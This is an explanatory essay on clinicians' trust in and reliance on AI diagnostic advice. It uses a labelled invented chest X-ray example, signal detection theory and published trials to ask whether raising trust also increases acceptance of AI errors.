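# Whether Raising Clinicians' Trust in AI Advice Also Makes Them Accept Its Errors

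## What trust in AI advice is, and how it differs from relying on it well

Clinicians in many hospitals now get advice from AI systems, such as a likely diagnosis, a warning that a patient is deteriorating, or a suggested drug. Chest X-rays are a common setting for this advice because they are the most common radiological examination worldwide. Gaube and colleagues point out in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023) that as long as the software does not diagnose on its own, its output is advice that a physician can accept or reject.

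Suppose an emergency doctor reads the chest X-ray of a breathless 70-year-old man and leans towards heart failure, but the AI suggests pneumonia. The doctor might have kept to the first reading if the AI had given only its diagnosis. But it also marks a hazy patch in the right lung with a box and explains in two sentences why such a patch suggests infection. The doctor finds this convincing, trusts the advice more and prescribes antibiotics, but the patient has heart failure.

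The hospital had a good reason to add the explanation. With a different patient, the AI would have been right and the doctor wrong, and the same kind of box and text would have corrected the diagnosis. The question is whether, across many patients, a hospital or designer that makes clinicians trust AI advice more also makes them accept more wrong recommendations, or whether their acceptance of right ones can rise alone. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a small 2026 survey in acute care, found that 45 of 57 respondents said understanding an AI's outputs increases their trust, and the same number were concerned about over-reliance.

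### An attitude and a behaviour

The most widely used definition of trust in this field comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. A doctor who could settle every diagnosis with an instant and infallible test would have no need to trust the AI, because the diagnosis would not be uncertain. *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) applied the same definition to hospitals. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

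Reliance means acting on the advice. Lee and See connect trust to reliance using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In the X-ray case, the doctor comes to believe that the AI has picked out the right patch of lung, feels more trust in its advice, intends to treat for pneumonia, and writes the prescription. Lee and See say that whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, the effort of using the system, perceived risk and the person's confidence in their own ability. A chest radiologist and a first-year resident who trust an AI equally may therefore treat its advice quite differently.

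Clinicians can come to trust a system more without relying on it more. A doctor may trust a system but have no time to open it. Professional duty also limits reliance. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, a 2025 qualitative study, duty-of-care requirements restricted how far clinicians would rely on the model, whatever they thought of its displays.

Clinicians can also follow advice they don't trust. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story of June 2023, describes an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that came up for a patient of the oncology nurse Melissa Beebe. Beebe was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and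 Beebe could have faced discipline for a mistaken one. She drew the blood, so the patient's chart would have shown that she relied on the alert, even though a questionnaire would have found that she had little trust in it.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes a case in which a sepsis alert led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Another nurse, Adam Hart, refused, saying that her failing kidneys could not clear them. The order changed only because a physician overheard the argument and prescribed dopamine instead.

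Rules are one reason people act on advice they do not much trust. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 experiment that recorded trust and acceptance separately, suggests others: the advice looks plausible, accepting it saves effort, or the clinician has no easy way to check it.

Trust and reliance also affect each other. Lee and See observe that people learn to trust a machine mostly by using it and watching what it does, and that they monitor a highly trusted machine less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. For example, a doctor who has stopped checking the AI's readings no longer collects the evidence that would lower their trust in it.

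Researchers do not all use the words this way. Some call acceptance of advice "demonstrated trust". Browne and colleagues use "reliance" for asking a system for a recommendation and "compliance" for following it, and they warn against inferring trust from a single behaviour. A higher trust score therefore does not establish that clinicians accept more errors, and an unchanged score does not rule it out. Few studies allow a direct comparison. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice, only five of which measured attitudes, actions and performance together.

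### Relying on advice well

Whether reliance is good depends on whether the advice is correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives the definitions now in general use. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Because the advice can be correct or incorrect and the clinician can accept or reject it, there are four possible outcomes.

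| | Clinician accepts the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is correct** | Appropriate reliance: the AI's reading is pneumonia, the patient has pneumonia, the doctor treats it | Under-reliance: the patient has pneumonia, but the doctor keeps to heart failure |
| **Advice is incorrect** | Over-reliance: the patient has heart failure, but the doctor treats pneumonia | Appropriate reliance: the doctor overrules the AI and treats heart failure |

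A clinician's overall acceptance rate adds up the left-hand column and hides the difference between its cells. Someone who accepts everything has a perfect record on correct advice and the worst possible record on incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis make this point about accurate systems in particular: users who go along with every suggestion may perform well, but they are merely complying. (How best to score the four cells is a dispute of its own.)

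Appropriate reliance requires a clinician to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. The second ability can fail even when the first doesn't. If Beebe was right about the alert, she could tell the difference, but hospital rules kept her from acting on it.

People often confuse appropriate reliance with calibration, the match between how reliable a person thinks the AI is and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Calibration is useful, but it is a lower standard than the appropriate reliance described in the table. If an AI reads nine films in ten correctly and a doctor believes exactly that, the doctor is perfectly calibrated. But if the doctor can't tell which films the AI has misread, and so always accepts its advice, the doctor will accept all of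 its errors.

Lee and See offer some terms for this gap. They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability, and from specificity, which is how closely it is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor whose trust has high specificity might rely on the AI for collapsed lungs but doubt it on early heart failure. This is closer to what the table requires, though it still distinguishes kinds of film, not individual films.

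Over-reliance therefore describes an outcome and does not necessarily imply carelessness. Lee and See allow that relying on imperfect automation may be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect. A tired resident who accepts a wrong reading from an AI with a better record than their own, on a film that most radiologists would have misread, has over-relied by this definition but may still have made a sensible choice.

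Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output without enough checking, is one way to end up in the over-reliance cell. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add that people may favour a system's output even when other information contradicts it. A participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, described reviewers who "just buy the AI's decision" over their own assessment. Accepting an error does not by itself prove automation bias, because the resident in the last paragraph may have checked the film carefully and still been fooled.

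The bias produces two kinds of error, which Parasuraman and Manzey describe in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, like the doctor who prescribes antibiotics for heart failure. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. Omissions also fit the four-cell table, though they are easy to overlook there because the table seems to require a recommendation. An X-ray that the system returns unmarked amounts to advice that there is nothing to find, and a radiologist who therefore misses a small tumour has accepted that advice.

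### Misuse and disuse before modern AI

Engineers and psychologists developed most of these ideas by studying autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. The field's terms come from a 1997 review by the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley of the engineering firm Honeywell. They used "misuse" to mean relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions, and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it.

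They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and false alarms often to designers who ignored how rare the target condition was. An alarm might catch 90% of patients with a condition and go off wrongly for 10% of those without it. If 1 patient in 100 has the condition, then among 1,000 patients the alarm catches 9 of the 10 who have it and goes off for 99 of the 990 who don't. Eleven in twelve alarms are false despite the 90% detection rate, so staff who learn to ignore the alarm are responding to what they see. Hospitals still have a similar problem. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false positives. Colleagues had trouble trusting the alerts, but hospital policy required staff to go and evaluate each one.

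Seven years later, Lee and See linked both terms to trust, writing that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. They open with examples of both. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Increasing trust would have helped the paper mills but not the ship. Their first recommendation to designers is therefore to "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust."

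Writers on clinical AI still repeat that advice. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues recommended that future work aim for clinicians to accept AI recommendations only when trust is warranted, rather than aim to raise trust or acceptance overall. Their recommendation suggests that researchers still often pursue the simpler goal of raising trust or acceptance.

### What people add to raise trust

A trust-raising intervention is any change to the AI, its presentation or its users' training that is meant to raise trust in the AI's advice, or that raises it in practice. The main kinds differ in what they show the clinician.

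- Explanations give reasons. A local explanation concerns one recommendation for one patient; a global one describes how the system works or performs in general.
- Heat maps are local explanations in the form of a picture. A coloured overlay marks the parts of an image that most influenced the output. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* gives the example of Grad-CAM, a technique that highlights the features of a brain scan behind its classification as a tumour.
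- Visible reasoning is a written chain of steps from the findings to the conclusion. The developers of one chest X-ray model, described in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), showed radiologists either a bare list of predicted abnormalities or the model's complete rationale with a structured report. A display of tool use works similarly, by listing the guidelines, calculators or records that the system consulted.
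- Stated accuracy is a figure for the system's record over many past cases, while stated confidence is an estimate for the case at hand.
- Source labels identify the adviser as an AI or a human expert. Researchers can vary the label and hold the advice fixed. In a 2021 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, as *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) notes, humans wrote all the advice and some of it carried an AI label.
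- Training teaches clinicians how the system works, how reliable to expect it to be and where it tends to fail.

Several of these appear in Lee and See's list of ways to make trust appropriate, which includes showing a machine's past performance, revealing its intermediate results in a form operators can understand, and training people in its expected reliability. Used as intended, each could lower trust as well as raise it. An honest accuracy figure for a poor system, for example, should make clinicians trust it less. But Lee and See also found that trust often depends on surface features of a display that have no obvious link to what the system can do. Written reasoning may have the same problem. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, a 2026 study of students, not clinicians, cautions that a fluent explanation may make advice seem more credible even when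 the reasoning behind it is weak.

The interventions also differ in whether they could help clinicians tell good advice from bad. An overall accuracy figure or a label naming the source is the same whether the AI reads a film correctly or not. A confidence score or heat map changes from film to film, so it could help. For example, the doctor in the emergency department might have looked at the box, seen that the haze spread well beyond it into both lungs, and gone back to a diagnosis of heart failure.

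## How more trust can raise accuracy and accepted errors together

When an AI draws a box on an X-ray, it leads some doctors towards the right diagnosis and others away from it. A hospital's gain over a year depends on how often its doctors accept correct advice, how often they accept incorrect advice, and how much of each the AI gives. A short formula relates these quantities to the share of patients who are diagnosed correctly. People can accept this formula whether or not they think hospitals should raise trust in AI.

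### The formula and an invented example

The AI's accuracy is p. Clinicians accept a share a₁ of its correct advice and a share a₀ of its incorrect advice. When they reject incorrect advice, they reach the right answer with probability r.

If each case has one right answer, a clinician can reach it by accepting correct advice, or by rejecting incorrect advice and then working out the answer alone. Adding the two gives:

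accuracy = p·a₁ + (1 − p)·(1 − a₀)·r

Clinicians who reject correct advice will be wrong, so those cases add nothing to accuracy. The formula includes r because a clinician who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still not find the right one. For example, a doctor may reject the AI's diagnosis of pneumonia and treat a clot in the lung when the patient has heart failure. If there are only two possible answers, such as tumour or no tumour, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so r is 1.

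The following figures are invented. An AI reads 1,000 chest X-rays and gets 800 right, so p is 0.80. Doctors accept 70% of its correct readings and 30% of its incorrect ones. When they reject an incorrect reading, they find the right one 60% of the time. The hospital then adds a persuasive written explanation to every reading, and doctors now accept 85% of the correct readings and 50% of the incorrect ones. The last column of the table shows the results if the hospital had instead added an informative box, which raises acceptance of correct readings to 85% but leaves acceptance of incorrect ones at 30%.

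| Per 1,000 X-rays (invented) | Before | Persuasive text | Informative box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 560 | 680 | 680 |
| Correct advice rejected | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Incorrect advice accepted | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Incorrect advice rejected, doctor then right | 84 | 60 | 84 |
| Incorrect advice rejected, doctor then wrong | 56 | 40 | 56 |
| **Final accuracy** | **64.4%** | **74.0%** | **76.4%** |

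The persuasive text raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, but it also increases over-reliance, raising acceptance of incorrect advice by 20 points. A trial that reported only accuracy would show accuracy 2.4 points lower with the text than with the box, but not the 40 extra patients whose doctors accepted a wrong reading. The text harmed 24 of those patients; the doctors would have misdiagnosed the other 16 on their own.

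Accuracy and accepted errors can rise together in real decisions too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets. Four were medical, covering skin cancer and colonoscopy, and most of the others had laypeople judging such things as fake hotel reviews. The study compared showing people the AI's advice with having a human and the AI judge separately, then having a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer, settle any disagreement. Compared with giving advice, this arrangement did 10.4 points better when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. It therefore let through more of the AI's errors but was about 4.5 points more accurate overall.

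Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that an intervention can improve decisions solely by making people follow more of an AI's recommendations. In their example, the AI is 70% accurate, and people follow half of its advice at random and get half of their decisions right. One intervention cuts acceptance to 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another raises acceptance to 90%, including all of the incorrect advice. Both interventions raise decision accuracy from 50% to 60%.

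### Threshold and discrimination

The persuasive text and the informative box affect doctors in different ways, and signal detection theory can separate the two effects. Psychologists first used the theory to study perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone in noise. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains that the listener has an impression of loudness on each trial and answers "yes" when it exceeds some level. Tones sound louder than noise on average, but some noise sounds louder than some tones. A listener who lowers the level for answering "yes" therefore catches more tones but also reports more that are not there.

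With AI advice, the impression is how convincing the advice seems. If we line up all 1,000 X-ray readings from least to most convincing, the correct readings form a hump towards the convincing end and the incorrect ones form another lower down, with a good deal of overlap. The doctor accepts every reading above an acceptance threshold. Then a₁ is the share of correct readings above the threshold, and a₀ is the share of incorrect readings above it.

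If the threshold slides down, both shares grow. To accept more correct advice without also accepting more incorrect advice, the doctor needs the humps to move apart. The distance between them is the doctor's discrimination. Its usual measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the two peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(a₁) − z(a₀)

Here z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is 1.04. A d′ of 0 means the doctor cannot tell correct advice from incorrect.

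Before the hospital changed anything, d′ was 0.52 − (−0.52), or 1.05 if the terms aren't rounded first. With the persuasive text, it is 1.04 − 0, or 1.04. The doctors distinguish correct readings from incorrect ones almost as well as before, and the text has only lowered their threshold, by about half a standard deviation. With the informative box, d′ rises to 1.56 because correct readings now look more convincing, while the threshold stays the same relative to the incorrect ones.

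Stanislaw and Todorov recount that in 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that different radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement turned out to come partly from differences in their thresholds, as well as in their skill. The percentage of correct answers depends on both, so it cannot separate them, whether radiologists are reading X-rays or clinicians are judging AI advice.

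Trust plausibly lowers people's threshold for accepting advice, and there is some evidence for this from outside medicine. In an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that people who trusted the system more also followed its recommendations more often (a correlation of 0.425). Trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI, and the correlation does not show that trust was the cause. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." If trust makes people check less, raising it could reduce their discrimination as well as their threshold. That would be worse than the effect of the invented persuasive text, which did not change discrimination.

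Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a framework for human oversight of AI in high-risk settings. They treat an error by the AI as the signal that the overseer must detect. This is equivalent to modelling acceptance, because a person who is quick to report errors has a high threshold for accepting advice. They also extend the framework to unfair outputs, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count a detection as right or wrong.

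Berger and colleagues applied this approach to their datasets. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and 20% of the cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a high threshold. This d′ isn't comparable with the 1.05 in the example because it leaves out cases where human and AI agreed from the start. The researchers concluded that people discriminated poorly and took too little advice. Across 16 conditions in which the AI explained itself, including one with dermatologists, they found no clear overall pattern of better discrimination or a lower threshold.

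A lower threshold can be the right response to an AI's suggestion. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who judges whether a signal is present, here a condition such as pneumonia, using both their own evidence and a system's alert. The best strategy in that model is to use a lower threshold when the system has raised an alert and a higher one when it hasn't. A doctor who needs less evidence of pneumonia after a good AI has suggested it is correctly treating the suggestion as evidence.

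### When the trade pays

Write Δa₁ and Δa₀ for the rises in acceptance of correct and incorrect advice. If r stays the same, it follows from the formula that accuracy improves when

p·Δa₁ > (1 − p)·r·Δa₀

The left side is the share of decisions that the intervention corrects, and the right side is the share that it changes from right to wrong. The right side includes r because accepting wrong advice lowers accuracy only when the doctor would otherwise have been right. For the persuasive text, the left side is 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 and the right side is 0.20 × 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.024. In every 1,000 X-rays, the text corrects 120 decisions and makes 24 wrong.

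The same changes in acceptance would lower clinicians' accuracy if the AI were right less than about 44% of the time. Solving the inequality for p gives this break-even point, 0.12 ÷ 0.27.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others. The text corrects five decisions for each one it spoils, so it remains a net benefit as long as an accepted error does less than five times as much harm as a missed piece of correct advice. This limit assumes that a mistake copied from the AI is no worse than one the doctor makes alone on the same X-ray. If only copied mistakes do the extra harm, the limit falls to 3.4 times.

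Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) give the general version of this calculation in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*. For any threshold, they multiply the probability of each of the four outcomes by that outcome's value and add up the results. The best threshold has the highest total.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the invented doctors' best threshold without the box is so low that they would accept 99% of correct readings and 90% of incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 80.4%. Accepting everything would give 80%, which still beats the 76.4% they reach with the informative box. The box makes them better judges of the AI's advice, but they still reject too much of it. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that in tasks with two possible answers, even people who can't tell correct advice from incorrect advice become more accurate as they accept more advice, as long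 as the AI is right more than half the time.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern. Three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents diagnosed 100 images of the ear, first alone and then, three months later, with an AI that was right on 95 of them. The professors were the most accurate alone, at 78.7% against 65.0% for the senior residents. But when the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, the professors accepted its advice 65.8% of the time and the senior residents 84.0%. With the AI, the senior residents were more accurate than the professors, at 93.8% against 89.7%. Every group would have done better by copying the AI. However, the study may overstate the benefit of deferring to the AI, because the researchers kept only images on which two otologists had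 fully agreed, which would tend to remove the difficult cases where a professor's doubts are most useful.

An AI's overall accuracy can also overstate the benefit of accepting more of its advice. Advice matters most when the clinician would otherwise have answered differently, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance only on cases where the human's and the AI's recommendations differ. The AI is usually less accurate in these cases because they exclude the easy ones on which everyone agrees. In Berger and colleagues' data, the AI was right 77% of the time overall but in only about 62% of disagreements. Each of their tasks had two possible answers, so r is 1. If an intervention raised both acceptance rates by the same amount in those disagreements, there would be no net gain once an accepted error did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as missing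 a piece of correct advice, compared with five times in the invented example.

### When the errors cluster

The calculation so far spreads the AI's errors evenly over patients. Suppose instead that 100 of its 200 errors fall among 120 patients with early lung cancer, so that it is correct for only 20 of them. If nothing else in the example changes, overall accuracy with the persuasive text still rises from 64.4% to 74.0%.

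Among the patients with cancer, however, correct diagnoses fall from 56 to 47, because the AI is right for only 17% of them, far below the 44% at which the text breaks even. Among the other 880 patients, correct diagnoses rise from 588 to 693, a gain of 105. The hospital is still worse off overall if each of the 9 lost cancer diagnoses matters more than about 12 times as much as a gain elsewhere. A missed cancer could easily be that much worse than a needless course of antibiotics.

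Uneven training data can cause clustered errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 laypeople to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with help from an AI. In one condition, the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases, which pushes a model towards diagnosing dengue. Participants relied on this version less appropriately than on one trained with balanced data. They also tended to neglect how common each disease is, and this tendency and the AI's bias reinforced each other. The study was small and online, and clinicians know far more about how rare dengue is, but they too may find it hard to notice one weak spot in a generally good system.

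A doctor who did know the weak spot could keep a high threshold for possible cancers and a low one for everything else, but would have to calculate the two thresholds separately. Lynn and colleagues show that when the penalty for an error varies evenly around an average, the best thresholds do not vary evenly around the best threshold for the average penalty.

### What the model leaves out

Clinicians sometimes accept part of an AI's advice and reject the rest. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, asked residents to score images on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for cancer, and to choose what to do next. When the AI's estimate was wrong, residents still followed it on management in 19.4% of the cases they had scored correctly. A study that recorded only the scores would have counted these cases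 as rejections of the advice, even though the patients would have received the care the advice implied.

The model also holds r fixed, but advice can prompt clinicians to re-examine the case. In the study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians who rejected the AI's advice chose a third diagnosis 14 times, one that matched neither the AI's answer nor their own earlier one. Some may have spotted something new because the AI disagreed with them, but others may have just read the same image differently after three months. An intervention that improves this second look can raise accuracy even if acceptance doesn't change. If the persuasive text in the invented example had also raised r from 0.6 to 0.8, accuracy would have reached 76.0% instead of 74.0%. Only 31.7% of the rejections in the ear study ended in the right diagnosis, but that figure understates r because it includes rejections of correct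 advice, which always lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Calculating d′ from two acceptance rates also assumes that both humps are bell-shaped and equally wide. If they aren't, Stanislaw and Todorov note, d′ can change when the threshold moves, even if discrimination stays the same. Researchers can test these assumptions by having clinicians rate how convincing each piece of advice seems, but not from yes-or-no answers alone.

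Finally, the formula leaves out a clinician's option to postpone the decision. The emergency doctor might order a blood test for heart failure or call a radiologist before treating anyone. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) suggests that this omission matters. In one of its experiments, whose participants were not clinicians, people with access to AI advice suspended judgement less often. Their confidence rose by 36 to 46 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the stakes, while their share of correct answers fell by 16 to 18 percentage points. A doctor who responded the same way might accept the AI's error instead of ordering the blood test.

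## The view that too little trust is the bigger problem

Advice cannot help a patient if the doctor ignores it. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient who had lived for 16 years with a fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body. Genetic tests on blood had found no cause. The researchers later gave the notes from the first visit to RaDaR, a language model they had trained to diagnose rare diseases. It proposed the disorder that the doctors did not consider until the fourth visit, and that a tissue biopsy then supported. Across 113 patients, RaDaR included the final diagnosis in a list of up to ten diseases at an earlier visit than the doctors named it in 61% of cases. The doctors never saw these lists, so the figure shows only how often RaDaR could have helped if they had seen the right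 diagnosis and not dismissed it.

Clinicians dismiss a lot of automated advice. *When Do Physicians Trust AI* (Kim, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which physicians overrode more than 90% of alerts from decision-support software. Many overrides seemed to come from overload rather than a judgement about the patient. But many alerts are false, so an override rate alone doesn't measure under-reliance.

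The argument for raising trust is strongest where the AI is more accurate than the clinician. For every 1,000 X-rays, the hypothetical doctors in the previous section rejected 240 correct readings and accepted only 60 incorrect ones, so a hospital that worries mainly about accepted errors is focusing on the smaller loss. When the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point, persuading the doctors to accept more of its advice corrects more diagnoses than it makes wrong.

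This argument holds only if the AI is better than the clinician in the cases where they disagree, and if distrust is the reason clinicians don't follow its correct advice. If they don't follow it for some other reason, such as never having seen it, more trust won't help.

### Physicians who scored below the AI they were using

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a trial that ran in late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases adapted from real patients. All the physicians could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing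 which group each physician was in.

The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, those with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians barely improved despite having access to a more accurate tool.

The trial didn't test whether the physicians saw the right answers and rejected them. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, lists dismissal of correct suggestions as one hypothesis, alongside poor prompting and anchoring on the physician's first idea. All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the model, but they had to decide what to ask it. The researchers had developed their own prompt over several rounds, and a physician who typed a narrower question may never have received the answer that scored 92%.

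A second trial used the same cases and scoring. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 clinicians a version of GPT-4 with fixed instructions. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then described where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the clinicians who used it.

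The gap that Goh and colleagues found had mostly closed in the study by Everett and colleagues, even though the model was of the same generation and no one tried to persuade clinicians that it was trustworthy. The new system showed every clinician the AI's full analysis, regardless of what they would have thought to ask. This suggests that much of the original problem was getting the advice to the physician. Still, Everett and colleagues did not vary trust. Among clinicians who saw the AI second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, but part of that gain could have come from having another look at the case.

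Other trials report gains. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, describes one in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. In a randomised trial of the RaDaR model, 76 physicians diagnosed rare diseases using internet search, either alone or with the model. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 28.0% with search alone and 49.4% with the model.

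In the RaDaR trial, physicians who had the model were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% for physicians without it. Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives about 33 confidently wrong diagnoses per 100 cases with the model and about 20 without it, even though total wrong diagnoses were lower with the model, at about 51 compared with 72. A physician who is unsure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test, so some of the remaining errors may have become harder to catch.

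Unlike these results, those in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) separate correct advice that physicians rejected from errors they accepted. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, which was no better than the AI's.

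In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of these and rejected it in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their answer in 31 of these and gave it up in 17. They therefore lost more than three times as many right answers by rejecting correct advice as by accepting incorrect advice.

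These counts are the clearest support for the view that clinicians trust AI too little. If the physicians had copied the AI in all 219 decisions, they would have got 171 right instead of 141. But they would have accepted 31 more errors as well as 61 more corrections, so copying would have been better only if an accepted error did less than about twice as much harm as a missed correction. These were quiz questions with no patient at risk. In a melanoma clinic, where the AI might call a cancer harmless, an accepted error could do more harm than that.

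The premise that AI can outperform physicians is probably better supported now than when Goh and colleagues ran their trial. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* cites work by Brodeur and colleagues in which a later reasoning model beat physicians on several benchmarks, some of them with real emergency department cases. The premise about distrust has less support. The 61 refusals show that physicians rejected correct answers they had seen, but not that trusting AI more in general would have changed those decisions without also changing the 31 sound ones.

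### How trust became a goal in itself

If distrust keeps good AI out of hospitals, it seems natural to measure success by how much clinicians trust the AI, and much of the research on explanations does this. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that measured the effect of explanations on clinicians' trust. The review records their results under the heading "Trust improvement": five reported an increase, three found no effect, and in two the result depended on the kind of explanation.

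The evidence was weak even as evidence about trust. The risk of bias was moderate or worse in all ten studies. One study had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. In the largest, 295 physicians in Taiwan reported their trust in an AI and their intention to use it, so the study measured attitudes rather than clinical decisions.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that trust in AI is "not inherently beneficial" because its recommendations can be wrong. Two of the ten studies they reviewed show why a trust score is a poor measure of success. In a 2023 chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, explanations made physicians without radiology training more accurate but had little or no effect on trust, so the explanations would have seemed a failure if judged by trust alone. In a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists making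 decisions about chemotherapy, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them spot the incorrect ones.

In a larger study, trust rose with little change in accuracy. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built an AI that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, if it finds at least two such features. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the picture.

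The study's 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without help, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both its diagnosis and its explanation. The diagnosis alone raised their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to melanomas and harmless moles, from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation raised it to 73.2%, but this increase was not statistically significant. Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation raised the clinicians' trust in the AI by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%.

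The 17.5% figure makes the increase sound larger than it was, since average trust scores rose by only 3.5%, from about 6.7 to about 7.0. The published figure presumably averages the percentage changes on individual images, which gives a lot of weight to images with low starting scores, because a move from 2 to 4 counts as a 100% increase. The phases also came in a fixed order, so some of the rise may reflect growing familiarity with the AI.

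With explanations, the clinicians agreed with the AI on 79.5% of images, up from 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, their agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. The study therefore can't establish whether the added trust led clinicians to accept more errors, though its results are consistent with a substantial increase.

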